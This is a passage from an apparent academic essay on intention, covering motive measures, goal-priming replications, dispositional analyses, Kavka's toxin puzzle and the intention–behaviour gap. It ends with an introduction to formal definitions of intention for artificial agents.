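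Stories and questionnaires seem to measure different motives, since people who score high on one are only slightly more likely to score high on the other. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined results from 6,151 people and found an average correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation (the wish for close relationships) and 0.04 for power, which could easily be zero.

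The low correlation might mean only that the story measure is unreliable. Critics have long pointed out that the same person's score can vary widely from one picture to the next. Defenders reply that people try to vary their stories, and that someone who has just written about winning a race may be ready to write about something else. She might still have a stable motive that shows in her total score.

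Unreliability would lower the correlation, but probably not this far. If both measures captured exactly the same motive, we would expect a correlation of

r = √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire)

If the two methods measured the same thing with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 means no random error, the expected correlation would be √0.32, or about 0.57. Random error alone could lower it to 0.13 only if the reliability of the stories were about 0.02, which would mean they measured almost nothing. More plausibly, the two methods measure different things.

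However, the stories and questionnaires may not both measure motives. In *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, people's questionnaire answers matched the personal goals they had committed to, but their stories did not. One interpretation is that people choose goals without knowing what they would enjoy. Another is that people's answers match their goals because they describe themselves consistently, and that their stories show an interest in a theme rather than a motive. Even if implicit motives are real, they are tendencies over a lifetime and need not explain a particular action. Someone who often writes about power may visit her brother for reasons other than feeling powerful.

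### Giving people a goal without their noticing

Priming means showing people a word or picture so that a related idea comes to mind more easily. *The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001) reports five experiments that used priming to try to give people the goal of performing well or cooperating. In the best-known design, students worked on two seemingly unrelated language puzzles. For some students, the first puzzle contained words such as "win" and "achieve", and these students did better than the others on the second puzzle. When questioned carefully, they said that the first puzzle had not influenced them.

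The students could see the words. Gollwitzer and Bargh call this kind of motivation unconscious because something in the environment, rather than a conscious choice, sets it off. In that sense, a student could have an unconscious goal and still be able to say what it was.

In *The Unconscious Will*, Custers and Aarts (2010) made a stronger claim, that people can pursue a goal without consciously deciding to. They acknowledged that people who see the cue words might consciously decide on the spot to do well, so they gave more weight to experiments that flashed the cue too briefly for anyone to see. In one, people could win money by squeezing a handgrip. They squeezed harder after a picture of a pound than after a picture of a penny, even when they could not consciously see the coin. In another, hidden words about physical effort made people start squeezing sooner, but people squeezed harder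 and for longer only if positive words such as "nice" appeared with them.

Custers and Aarts concluded that two processes can lead people to pursue a goal unconsciously: the idea of an outcome prepares the action, and the outcome's association with reward makes the person put in effort. They also reported that people who worked harder generally described themselves as more motivated, but that the hidden words did not affect these descriptions. However, if people's descriptions follow their effort, and the words increase their effort, the words should also change the descriptions slightly, and a small experiment could miss such a small effect.

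### Replications and publication bias

In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the achievement experiment with 98 people and found no benefit. They then tried it with 66 people and a five-minute delay before the test, because Bargh and colleagues had found that a delay strengthened the effect. They again found no benefit.

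Psychologists usually measure such effects by d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and found an average d of 0.37. If that is the true size, a randomly chosen person who saw the cue would outscore a randomly chosen person who did not about 60 percent of the time. An experiment with 98 people split into two equal groups would fail to detect an effect of this size more than half the time, so the result from Harris and colleagues' first experiment is not decisive by itself.

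The average of 0.37 is probably too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if failures go unpublished, the small published studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Dai and colleagues found this pattern. One correction, called PET, fits a line through the results:

d = a + b × SE

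Here SE is the standard error, which measures how imprecise a study is, and a is the effect expected in a perfectly precise study. A related method, PEESE, uses SE² in place of SE. Other corrections start from an assumption about which results researchers left unpublished.

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) instead collected 70 close replications, nearly all published by 2019. These covered many kinds of priming, including showing people words about old age to try to make them walk slowly.

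| Studies and correction | Average d |
|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, no correction | 0.37 |
| The same studies, corrected by PEESE | 0.29 |
| The same studies, if researchers often left out results that were not significant in either direction | 0.27 |
| The same studies, corrected by PET | 0.15 |
| The same studies, if researchers often left out results that were not significantly positive | 0.03 |
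| Mac Giolla and colleagues, 18 replications involving an original author | 0.40 |
| 52 replications by independent teams | 0.002 |
| 27 preregistered replications | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is real. They prefer the correction that leaves an effect of 0.27 to the one that leaves 0.03, because the published effects include negative ones. But most researchers in this field predict an effect in a particular direction, and someone who found that achievement words made people do worse might well have left the result unpublished. The harsher correction therefore deserves more weight than Dai and colleagues give it. They also used a newer method and found that the effect remained significant even if journals strongly favoured positive results. However, no such method can fully correct for researchers who tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

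Preregistration makes that harder, because researchers have to publish their plan before they collect the data. Only three of the 224 reports that Dai and colleagues included were preregistered, and on average their studies found no effect. Dai and colleagues considered three reports too few to overturn the rest. The other review includes more preregistered replications, which had similar results to those three reports.

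None of the 52 independent replications produced a significant effect in the original direction, while 12 of the 18 that involved an original author did. Defenders of priming say that its effects depend on subtle features of the setting, which the original researchers may know best. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so the skill needed to produce the effects would have to be very rare. If some researchers do have it, they need to describe it well enough for others to repeat their results.

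Goals may work better than other primes. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues found an average d of about 0.35 for words connected to an action or goal, and larger effects when people valued the goal. But when Dai and colleagues looked only at primes of this kind, the PET correction reduced the effect to 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

Researchers also disagree about goal priming in workplaces. Shanks and Vadillo warned in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* that studies outside the laboratory were too small and showed signs of publication bias. Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023) responded with *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*.

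Individual effects can also vary widely around an average. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critical commentary, objects that Dai and colleagues do not say what range of effects to expect in new studies. Their main model implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the effect in a new study could be anywhere from about -0.4 to 1.15. The commentary also points out that most of the studies used visible cues. Even a reliable average would therefore not show that people had acquired goals they were unaware of.

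There is no widely repeated experiment in which independent researchers can give someone a goal without her noticing, though some cues may well influence some behaviour. Even if the handgrip experiment with coins is sound, it did not give the participants an unnoticed goal, because they already knew they were trying to win money, and the coins affected only how hard they tried.

### Whether a primed goal is an intention

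Suppose that the achievement words did make a student work harder. Whether she thereby acquired an intention depends on what an intention requires.

Someone could argue that the student did intend to do well. An intention in action does not require a decision, since Mara locks her door on purpose without deliberating. The student searches for answers, keeps going when she does not find them, and has partly failed if she leaves the puzzle unfinished. Doing well would therefore be one of her goals by Duff's test.

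In an experiment that Custers and Aarts describe, a goal even seemed to lead people to a new means. Some of the teenagers and young adults taking part were first shown hidden words about socialising. All of them then took a test of their skill with a computer mouse, and were told that anyone who finished with time to spare could enter a lottery for tickets to a student party. Those who had been shown the words worked faster. Working quickly with a mouse is not a habitual way of meeting friends, so the effect resembles the way an intention leads a person to take the necessary means, rather than a trained reflex.

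But these people seem to have had a goal without commitment. On Bratman's account, an intention settles a question and then limits what else a person can sensibly plan. The words did not settle anything for the student, who had already agreed to do the puzzle. They gave her no reason to turn down other plans, and if their effect wore off after ten minutes, she would not have changed her mind or broken a resolution. The young people at the computer did not have to look for a means either, because the experimenters told them how to get the tickets. The effect was stronger in those who had more positive associations with socialising, so the words may simply have made them want to go to the party more.

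Philosophers will reject this argument if they think an intention is just whatever guides behaviour towards a goal. But something guided Mrs GP's anarchic hand towards the fish bones, and she did not intend to eat them. These philosophers could reply that Mrs GP resisted her hand, while the student willingly kept working. That difference is real, but the student was willing because she had consciously agreed to do the puzzle, not because of a separate intention she had failed to notice.

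A cue can also lead to an ordinary intention. *Explaining the Behavioral Influences of the Environment* (2024) gives the example of someone who walks past a gym, wonders whether she should exercise more, and commits to doing so. She knows what she intends, even if she forgets that seeing the gym prompted the idea. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* distinguishes a conscious decision influenced by an unnoticed cue, like hers, from a decision that is itself unconscious.

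Someone's conduct over months could give better evidence of an unconscious intention than an hour-long priming experiment can. Suppose Nora denies any interest in her brother's will, but she turns down a job abroad that would end her visits, befriends his solicitor, and loses interest in her brother as soon as he disinherits her. These choices would suggest that she had settled on getting the money and was planning around it. We would still need to rule out that she was lying, or that she had no plan and gave in to a strong desire each time.

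### What people's own reports can establish

When Mara says she is going to visit her brother on Saturday, she is telling us what she has settled on doing. She might be lying or have forgotten a change of plan, but none of these experiments suggests that people are often wrong about what they intend. Her account of her goal is also good evidence, and we can check it by seeing what she would count as failure.

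Her claim that worry moved her, rather than the wish to see her old friend, is less secure. It implies something about what she would have done without the worry, which she cannot observe. Still, she remembers thinking about her brother alone in his house all week, which an observer may not know. Nisbett and Wilson give us reason to treat her explanation as evidence that could be wrong, but not to ignore it.

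By comparing groups, experimenters can discover that a cue raised the average score, but not which students it affected. A student who saw the word "achieve" and did well might have done just as well without it. If she says she worked hard because she enjoys puzzles, she may be right, so experimenters cannot simply replace her explanation with a better one.

A person's silence is even weaker evidence that she was unaware of something. Many of the people who accepted the wrong photograph had noticed the swap but said nothing, because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the experiment. To show that somebody was unaware of an intention, researchers would have to ask her about it directly while she still had it, and give her no reason to hide the answer.

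## Intention as a disposition to act, and studies of whether people do what they intend

Researchers can wait until Saturday and see whether Mara boards the train instead of relying on what she says about her plans. If an intention were just a disposition to act, her behavior would be the best evidence of what she intends. But many people who say they intend to exercise or get vaccinated never do. Something may have blocked their dispositions, they may have had only a wish, or intending may be more than being disposed to act.

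### The simple analysis

On the simplest dispositional view, a person intends to do something if and only if she would do it when the occasion arose and nothing prevented her. Seebaß and colleagues trace such views to behaviourist psychologists, including Watson and Skinner, who tried to explain conduct without mentioning consciousness. According to Skinner, a researcher who calls food a hungry animal's goal means only that food is a powerful incentive for the animal and that he has chosen to describe its behaviour in relation to food. Philosophers such as Ryle, who treated motives as dispositions, developed their own versions.

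If every disposition to act counts as an intention, people have too many intentions. Mara would snap at her brother if he complained about the tea when she was tired and nobody stopped her, but she does not intend to. A man who drives to his office every weekday may set off for the swimming pool on Saturday and find himself in the office car park. He acted on his disposition to turn towards the office, although he intended to go swimming.

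A defender could reply that people do not do these things on purpose, and restrict the analysis to dispositions to act intentionally. That makes the analysis less informative, because it then uses intentional action to explain intention. It also doesn't help with Mara, who was undecided on Tuesday but would decide the next day to visit her brother. It was already true on Tuesday that she would visit him on purpose on Saturday if nothing prevented her, so the analysis implies that she had the intention before she formed it.

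### Intentions that never show

A glass in thick padding is still fragile, although it will not break if dropped. Similarly, suppose a man intends to get up when his alarm rings, not knowing that an illness has paralysed his legs overnight. He will stay in bed, but because the paralysis is what prevents him from getting up, he can still count as disposed to get up, and so as intending to, on the simple analysis.

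Forgetting is harder to classify. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes an experiment in which 8 percent of healthy young people forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24 percent forgot when their attention was divided. They had presumably not changed their minds in that time. If forgetting counts as something that prevented them, the simple analysis correctly implies that they still intended to act. But if boredom, temptation and second thoughts count as well, the analysis amounts to little more than the claim that a person intends whatever she would do unless something stopped her, and far too many actions fit that description.

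Imagining a reminder helps to separate these cases. When a friend mentions an unposted letter, someone who forgot to post it will usually say "Oh no!" and look for a postbox, while someone who decided not to post it will not.

Other dispositions, which philosophers call finkish, vanish just when they are about to show. For example, a fragile glass might sit beside a device that would harden it the moment anything was about to hit it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if someone threw a stone at it, because it would no longer be fragile when the stone arrived.

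The same can happen with an intention. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to jump from a ten-metre diving board on Friday. She pays for a lesson and turns down an invitation to lunch that day, but when she looks over the edge, she loses her nerve and climbs down. It is more natural to say that she intended to jump until she looked down, but the simple analysis implies that she never did, because no obstacle stopped her. Cases like hers are probably common, since Sheeran and Webb report that people who make plans while calm or well fed often fail to allow for how they will feel later.

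### A cluster of tendencies

The diver's conduct during the week suggests a better analysis, on which an intention is a cluster of tendencies:

- to act when the person believes that the time has come
- to look for means and take any steps that she needs to take first
- to rule out plans that would conflict with the action
- to treat the question as closed unless something important changes

The list comes largely from Bratman's theory of plans, although he also treats some of its items as demands a planner ought to meet. We can say the diver intended to jump, even though her tendency to jump would disappear at the edge, because she arranged a lesson and kept Friday free. By contrast, on Tuesday Mara had not looked up any trains and might still have promised to sing at rehearsal. She also doesn't look for opportunities to snap at her brother or keep Saturday evening free for it.

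A person can intend to do something without having all of these tendencies. Someone who intends to blink at three o'clock has no means to look for, and a disorganised man may fail to buy a ticket for a journey he intends to make. But if a person lacks most of the tendencies, there is little reason to say that he intends the action.

Seebaß and colleagues doubt that any analysis of this kind can succeed. It doesn't follow that an intention is only a disposition to behave just because people have to rely on behaviour when they ascribe intentions to infants. This is a good objection to definitions that mention only persistence and flexibility, since a self-guided missile meets them by continuing towards its target and correcting its course. It is a weaker objection to the cluster analysis, because closing a question and ruling out other plans involve thinking as well as behaving.

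The cluster analysis has more trouble explaining how people know what they intend. Mara discovered her quick temper much as her brother did, by noticing how often she snapped. But she knew she intended to visit him because she had made up her mind, not because she noticed that she had begun to read timetables. Adding a tendency to say "I'm going" to the cluster would not explain how she knows that she intends to go.

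One solution is to treat the tendencies as effects of an underlying state. A glass cracks in boiling water and shatters on a stone floor because of how its material is structured. Mara's tendencies may all come from her having settled the question. Her intention would then be that settled state, and we would recognise it by the tendencies it produces. We cannot tell from her behaviour whether her intention is the tendencies themselves or their source, because she would behave the same way in either case.

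### What commitment adds to desire

Güver treats desires as dispositions too, so calling an intention a disposition does not distinguish it from a desire. The difference is that someone with an intention tends to treat the question of what to do as closed. Suppose a friend offers Mara a concert ticket for Saturday evening. On Tuesday, before she had decided to visit her brother, she would have considered whether she would rather hear the concert or see him. On Thursday, after deciding, she says that she will be away. Her commitment has changed which desires she takes into account, even if it has not changed their strength.

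This also explains why the strongest disposition need not be an intention. A man who has given up smoking may want a cigarette more than he wants his evening walk. If he keeps the evening free for the walk, throws away his cigarettes and refuses to reconsider whether to smoke, he intends to walk and does not intend to smoke. He may still smoke, because a tendency to resist a desire can fail.

### The toxin puzzle

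Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined an offer that tests whether a person can form an intention just for the benefit of having it. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin, because the money will already be in your account, and you are free to change your mind.

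The offer looks easy to accept until you try to work out how to win:

1. You might plan to form the intention, collect the money and leave the toxin alone. But if you plan not to drink it, you do not intend to drink it.
2. You might resolve to drink it after all, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking will make no difference.
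3. You therefore expect to have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Knowing this at midnight, you find that you cannot settle on drinking.
4. You could give yourself a reason by signing an agreement to hand all your money to your least favourite political party if you do not drink. But the contract forbids incentives of this kind, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

Kavka concluded from this difficulty that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people give themselves, you could issue one at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink the toxin. So people cannot intend whatever they want, much as they cannot believe whatever they want.

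The first half of this account explains why it would be useless to mutter "I will drink that toxin". Muttering would not make you someone who was going to drink it. The second half is more controversial. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes a man named Fred who puts the toxin in the tea he drinks every afternoon, expecting to forget that it is there. At midnight Fred intends to drink it unwittingly, although he knows that he will have no reason to. He wins nothing because he breaks the rule against forgetting, but his intention does not seem to rest on a reason for drinking. Kavka's defenders could answer that Fred intends instead to arrange things so that he drinks the toxin, and that he makes these arrangements tonight, for the money.

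Mele's other character, Ted, used to mistake toxins for water or iced tea, and when he became more careful he started drinking them in his sleep. He learns that an evil genius is making sure he drinks every non-fatal liquid toxin near him. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and become rich. He has no more reason to drink it than anyone else, but he is confident that he will.

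So most people may fail to win partly because of what they believe. Mele mentions the view that nobody can intend to do something while believing that she probably won't do it. Unlike Ted, most of us expect that we won't drink the toxin.

Ted still has a difficulty, because he was taught that people do things intentionally only if they have a reason to. He has no reason to drink the toxin, so he should expect to drink it by accident as usual, and it is odd to intend to do something while being sure that one will not do it intentionally. Ted then recalls that he never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. He would have no reason to abandon this one, since he would end up drinking the toxin anyway. He concludes that the intention would last until the next day and lead him to drink on purpose. He settles on stirring the toxin into a milk shake to improve the taste.

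If this story is coherent, a person can intend to do something, and do it intentionally, without any reason to. But the milk shake weakens the example, because being able to choose how the toxin tastes looks like a reason to drink it on purpose. Ted is more useful as a counterexample to the simple dispositional analysis. Long before he met the billionaire, he was disposed to drink any toxin near him, even though he was trying hard to avoid toxins. He had the tendency to drink but none of the other tendencies in the cluster.

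The puzzle also shows how far people can rely on their tendency not to reopen a question. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could win the million by promising herself to drink the toxin, and would then have to drink it. An ordinary planner can see at midnight that drinking will be pointless, and she knows that she will not drink just for the sake of consistency, even though nothing important will have changed by the afternoon and she might seem to have no excuse for reconsidering.

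### Intention as a score

Psychologists cannot observe intentions directly, so they usually ask people what they intend. For instance, someone might read "I intend to engage in physical activity at least five times per week" and rate her agreement from 1 to 7. Researchers often average her answers to several such items and record what she does over the following weeks or months. In many studies, they also have to rely on her own report of what she did.

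Researchers calculate how closely intention scores match behaviour. Sheeran (2002) combined ten earlier reviews, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six reviews covering 465 studies and found an average of 0.42. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 in 92 studies with 47,548 participants. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that is associated with variation in intention, which is 28 percent for Sheeran's figure and 18 percent for Conner and Norman's.

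Neither percentage measures how many people do what they intend. The correlation would be perfect if everyone exercised exactly half as often as they intended, even though nobody would have kept to their plan. If everyone rated their intention the same, no correlation could be calculated, even if they all exercised. *Beyond the cross‐section* (2025) therefore distinguishes research on explained variance, which uses such correlations, from research on action control, which counts how many people act on their intentions.

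The correlation also reflects what people were already doing. Someone who went running last month is more likely both to say she will run next month and to do it. When Conner and Norman took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22. This test may be too strict, because last month's running may have come from the intention she still has.

Even when a person's behaviour matches their intention, the intention may not have produced it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention*, someone intends to skip breakfast and does so because they forget about it.

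### Changing people's intentions

To find out whether intentions affect behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that did this. Experimenters randomly assigned people to a treatment, such as a persuasive message, or to a comparison group. Each treatment significantly changed people's intention scores, and the experimenters then checked whether behaviour changed too.

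Conner and Norman compare the results with those of later reviews by Rhodes and Dickau (2012) and McDermott and colleagues (2016). The table below again gives effects as d, in standard deviations.

| Experiments | Difference in intention (d) | Difference in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 47 that changed intentions significantly | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Webb and Sheeran, 15 that did not | 0.07 | 0.20 |
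| Rhodes and Dickau, 11 on physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 25 on physical activity or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The main result means that a randomly chosen treated person would have a higher intention score than a randomly chosen untreated person about 68 percent of the time, and do more of the behaviour about 60 percent of the time. Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects.

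These results suggest that intentions influence behaviour, but not all of the 0.36 is due to them. The 15 experiments that hardly changed intentions still changed behaviour by 0.20, perhaps because the treatments made people more confident that they could act. Compared with those 15, the other experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more but behaviour by only 0.16 more. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

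The way Webb and Sheeran chose experiments probably also makes behaviour seem to change less, relative to intention, than it really does. They chose experiments in which the change in intention was statistically significant, and some of those changes will have been significant partly by luck, so the average effect on intention, 0.66, is probably too high. They did not select experiments by their effect on behaviour, so the same bias need not affect that average, 0.36.

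Changing people's intentions had more effect on their behaviour when they had more control over it, and less when they were likely to act from habit. We would expect this if an intention is a disposition that obstacles and other dispositions can block. But Sheeran and Webb report that a moderate amount of experience makes people more likely to do what they intend, apparently because their intentions become more stable. Intentions predict behaviour less well only when people have so much experience that the behaviour becomes automatic.

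### How many people fail to act

Researchers who study action control divide people into those who intend to do something and those who do not, and then record who does it. Sheeran called people who intend to act but don't "inclined abstainers", and found that they account for most of the gap between intention and behaviour. People who act without having intended to are less common.

In pooled results for physical activity, about 39 percent of participants intended to be active and succeeded, 33 percent intended to but failed, 26 percent neither intended to be active nor were, and 4 percent did more than they had intended. Researchers estimated that 47.6 percent of those who intended to be active failed.

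Lower figures from two recent surveys are less informative. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) reports that about 35 percent of students who intended to exercise regularly were not doing so. But the students reported their intentions and their activity in the same survey, so the figure does not show what they did afterward. In *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination* (2026), 30 percent of health workers who intended to have a flu vaccine had not had one in the previous season. This compares a current intention with past behavior, so someone who had only just decided to be vaccinated would be counted as having failed to act on her intention.

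Any such figure also depends on who counts as an intender. The student survey counted everyone whose average intention score was at least 4.0. A higher threshold would have left out students with weaker intentions and probably reduced the share who failed to do what they intended. The behaviour matters too, because getting one injection is easier than exercising every week.

### Specific goals

According to Seebaß and colleagues, extensive research by the psychologists Locke and Latham shows that people with specific goals do better than people who aim only to do their best. For example, someone who wants to write a certain number of pages over the weekend will tend to write more than someone who wants to write as much as possible.

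Carver and Scheier's control theory, which resembles Castelfranchi's account of goals, offers an explanation. People notice more easily that they have fallen short of a specific goal than of a vague one. A writer who wants ten pages and has four on Saturday night knows that she is behind, but if she only wants to do her best, she can nearly always tell herself that she is doing it.

On this explanation, a specific goal should help only if people check their progress. Sheeran and Webb report that few people monitor their household energy use or check their bank balance regularly, partly because they want to keep thinking well of themselves. Sheeran and Webb call this the Ostrich Problem.

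Specific goals may also work for reasons other than their precision. Sheeran and Webb's example, "gain an A grade", is demanding as well as specific, so comparing it with "do your best" cannot show which feature helped. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a specific goal that is easy to reach.

### If-then plans

A person can also specify when she will act. Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention and recommends the form "If I encounter situation x, then I will show goal-directed response y!" A student who wants a good mark might decide that if a friend invites her to a party, she will refuse at once.

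Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that an if-then plan links a cue to a response, so the person no longer has to choose when to act. According to Seebaß and colleagues, she notices the cue more readily and responds without another conscious decision, even if experimenters flash the cue too briefly for her to see it. This last claim needs the same caution as other experiments with hidden cues. By making an if-then plan, she deliberately gives herself a disposition to act. This is easier for her than for the person offered the toxin deal, because she has a reason to do what she plans.

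Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). They found an average effect of 0.65, nearly as large as the change in intentions in Webb and Sheeran's experiments. In 2024 Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer published a review of 642 tests with a much smaller average. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives these figures:

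| Estimate from the 2024 review | Average d |
|---|---|
| All outcomes, including thoughts and feelings | 0.36 |
| Behaviour only | 0.27 |
| All outcomes, after a trim-and-fill correction for publication bias | 0.35 |
| All outcomes, after a robust Bayesian correction | 0.15 |

As with priming, the estimated size of the effect depends on what one assumes about unpublished studies. If the effect is 0.27, a randomly chosen person who made a plan would do better than one who did not about 58 percent of the time. If it is 0.15, they would do better about 54 percent of the time. The corrected figures cover all outcomes, so we can't get the corrected effect on behaviour from them. It may be very small, since the uncorrected effect on behaviour is below the overall average.

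If-then plans take little time or effort to make, so even a small benefit could be worth having. They helped more when people were highly motivated to reach the goal and when they rehearsed the plan. This suggests that plans mostly help people who have already committed to a goal, and do little for people who haven't.

### Whether the gap counts against the dispositional view

A disposition does not have to show itself every time. If one kind of cup survived half its falls and another survived nearly all of them, we would call the first kind more fragile. In the pooled exercise studies, about 52 percent of the people who intended to be active did what they intended, while only about 14 percent of those who did not intend to be active were active anyway. This difference fits the view that intending involves a disposition to act, even though nearly half of the people who intended to be active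 failed to follow through.

When a person fails to act on an intention, a defender of this view can say that something blocked the disposition, but needs evidence of the obstacle apart from the failure itself. Researchers have found some. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, and suggest that such people may have less time and money to carry out their plans. Sheeran and Webb describe a study in which people who were worried about a psychotherapy appointment were less likely to attend, despite strong intentions to go.

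If-then plans are meant to make people notice the right moment to act, so they should close much of the gap if forgetting and missed opportunities are the main obstacles. The modest effects in the 2024 review suggest either that these obstacles explain only part of the gap or that a plan often fails to overcome them. Tiredness, for example, can also keep someone from going running when the alarm rings, and a plan does not reduce it.

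Some apparent failures to act on an intention are changes of mind. If a woman decides in January to run every week but gives up in February, she is not failing to do what she intends when she doesn't run in March, because she no longer intends to run. Conner and Godin (2007) found a correlation of 0.60 between intention and behaviour among people with relatively stable intentions, and 0.27 among those with less stable ones. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, likewise found that people are more likely to carry out intentions to exercise if those intentions are stable and do not conflict with their other goals.

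In a study that Conner and Norman describe, people's intentions to eat healthily predicted changes in their diet six years later, especially if the intentions had stayed stable for the first six months. Such results support the cluster analysis better than the simple one, because resisting reconsideration and ruling out conflicts seem to help people act.

### Intentions, wishes and predictions

In other apparent failures, the person may never have had an intention. Conner and Norman quote one dictionary that defines an intention as a conscious decision made beforehand, and another source that defines it as a "mental disposition" to commit to doing or not doing something. In the theory of planned behaviour, which many questionnaires follow, intentions indicate how hard people are willing to try. We cannot tell from a single score which of these it measures.

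Suppose a woman rates her intention to exercise at 5 out of 7. She may be undecided but leaning towards it, or she may have decided and be allowing for possible injury. She may also have decided on three sessions a week when the question mentions five. If researchers count everyone with such a score as intending to exercise, some of the people who seem not to act on their intentions will be people who never decided to exercise.

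High scores can be misleading too. People can circle 7 on a questionnaire because it seems to be the right answer, even though they couldn't acquire an intention to drink the toxin just by wanting the million dollars. A treatment that makes exercise sound admirable might raise people's scores more than it changes their plans, which could help explain why intentions seem to change more than behaviour in experiments.

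A score may also be a prediction. A man who has cycled to work for years may circle 7 because he expects to continue, and his answer will be accurate even if he has never thought of cycling as something to decide about. The forgetful man who intends to post his bills might choose a low score because he doubts that he will. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking people separately what they want, what they have decided and what they expect, but not if they combine the answers into one score.

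Still, questionnaires do seem to measure more than idle wishes. Experiments that raise the scores usually change behaviour as well, and intentions predict changes in behaviour that past behaviour alone does not. It is safer to treat the scores as a rough measure of intention, mixed with desires and expectations, than as reports of what people will do. Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, criticise an online study of nearly 8,000 people for claiming in its title that the treatments "motivate action to address climate change" when the researchers had measured only stated intentions.

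Researchers could improve on such scores by recording what people do before the time for action arrives. Sheeran and Webb point out that someone who states a strong intention to use condoms may never buy any. One omission does not prove that she was insincere, because people can fail to take the steps needed to do what they really intend. But if she also accepts plans that conflict with her stated intention and reconsiders it every day, she probably has not decided. Preparations can also mislead, since Mara might have bought a refundable ticket on Tuesday while she was still making up her mind.

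## Formal definitions of intention and their use on artificial agents

Someone who rates the statement "I intend to exercise" at 6 out of 7 can decide for herself what "intend" means. A computer scientist needs a more exact definition to design a program that sticks to its plans, or to work out what a program was aiming at when it caused an accident. Some formal definitions describe how long an agent keeps a goal, which suits prospective intentions like Mara's on Thursday. Others identify the results that gave the agent a reason to act, which suits further intentions.

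### A goal that persists

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed part of Bratman's theory of plans in formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). On their definition, an agent has a persistent goal that p, where p is some state of affairs, if and only if:

- it has the goal that p will be true later
- it believes that p is not true now
- it will not give up the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

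To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of doing it right after believing that one is about to do it. The clause about belief excludes accidents. If Mara intends to travel to her brother's town, but boards the wrong train, falls asleep and wakes up there, she has not carried out her intention. A variant of the definition covers people who intend a result, such as becoming rich, before they know how they will achieve it.

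Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical, because only success or impossibility can end it. Mara would have to continue her journey even if she heard that friends had arrived to look after her brother, since she could still make the visit and had not yet made it. They therefore added a version in which the goal depends on a further condition, and the agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe the condition is false. Mara's intention might depend on her brother being alone, and Nora's on his being likely to leave her money. The definition then includes motives in a limited way, as beliefs whose loss would end the intention.

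Even the relaxed version describes a steadier agent than most people. The woman who lost her nerve on the diving board still thought she could jump, and her reasons for jumping had not changed, so this definition, like the simple dispositional analysis, implies that she never intended to jump. This may not matter to a programmer, who can build a system that never fails in this way. As an account of people, though, the definition is less plausible than the view that an intention is a cluster of tendencies, any of which can fail.

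Side effects are also awkward for this theory. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent's goals include everything true in all the futures it has chosen from those it thinks possible. Mara believes that if she visits her brother she will miss rehearsal, so missing rehearsal is technically one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque could reply that it need not be a persistent goal, because she would drop it if she heard that the choirmaster had moved rehearsal to Sunday. But the third condition is about what the agent actually does. If nobody moves the rehearsal, Mara keeps the goal until she has missed rehearsal, so the goal counts as persistent. To exclude it, a definition has to refer to what she would do if things were different.

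### Guaranteeing the outcome

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Ward, MacDermott and colleagues revised it in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Both groups use causal models, in which arrows connect variables and a rule specifies how each variable depends on those with arrows leading to it. One variable represents the agent's decision, others represent outcomes or chance events, and variables called utilities measure how good the result is for the agent. Someone using the model can intervene by setting a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it.

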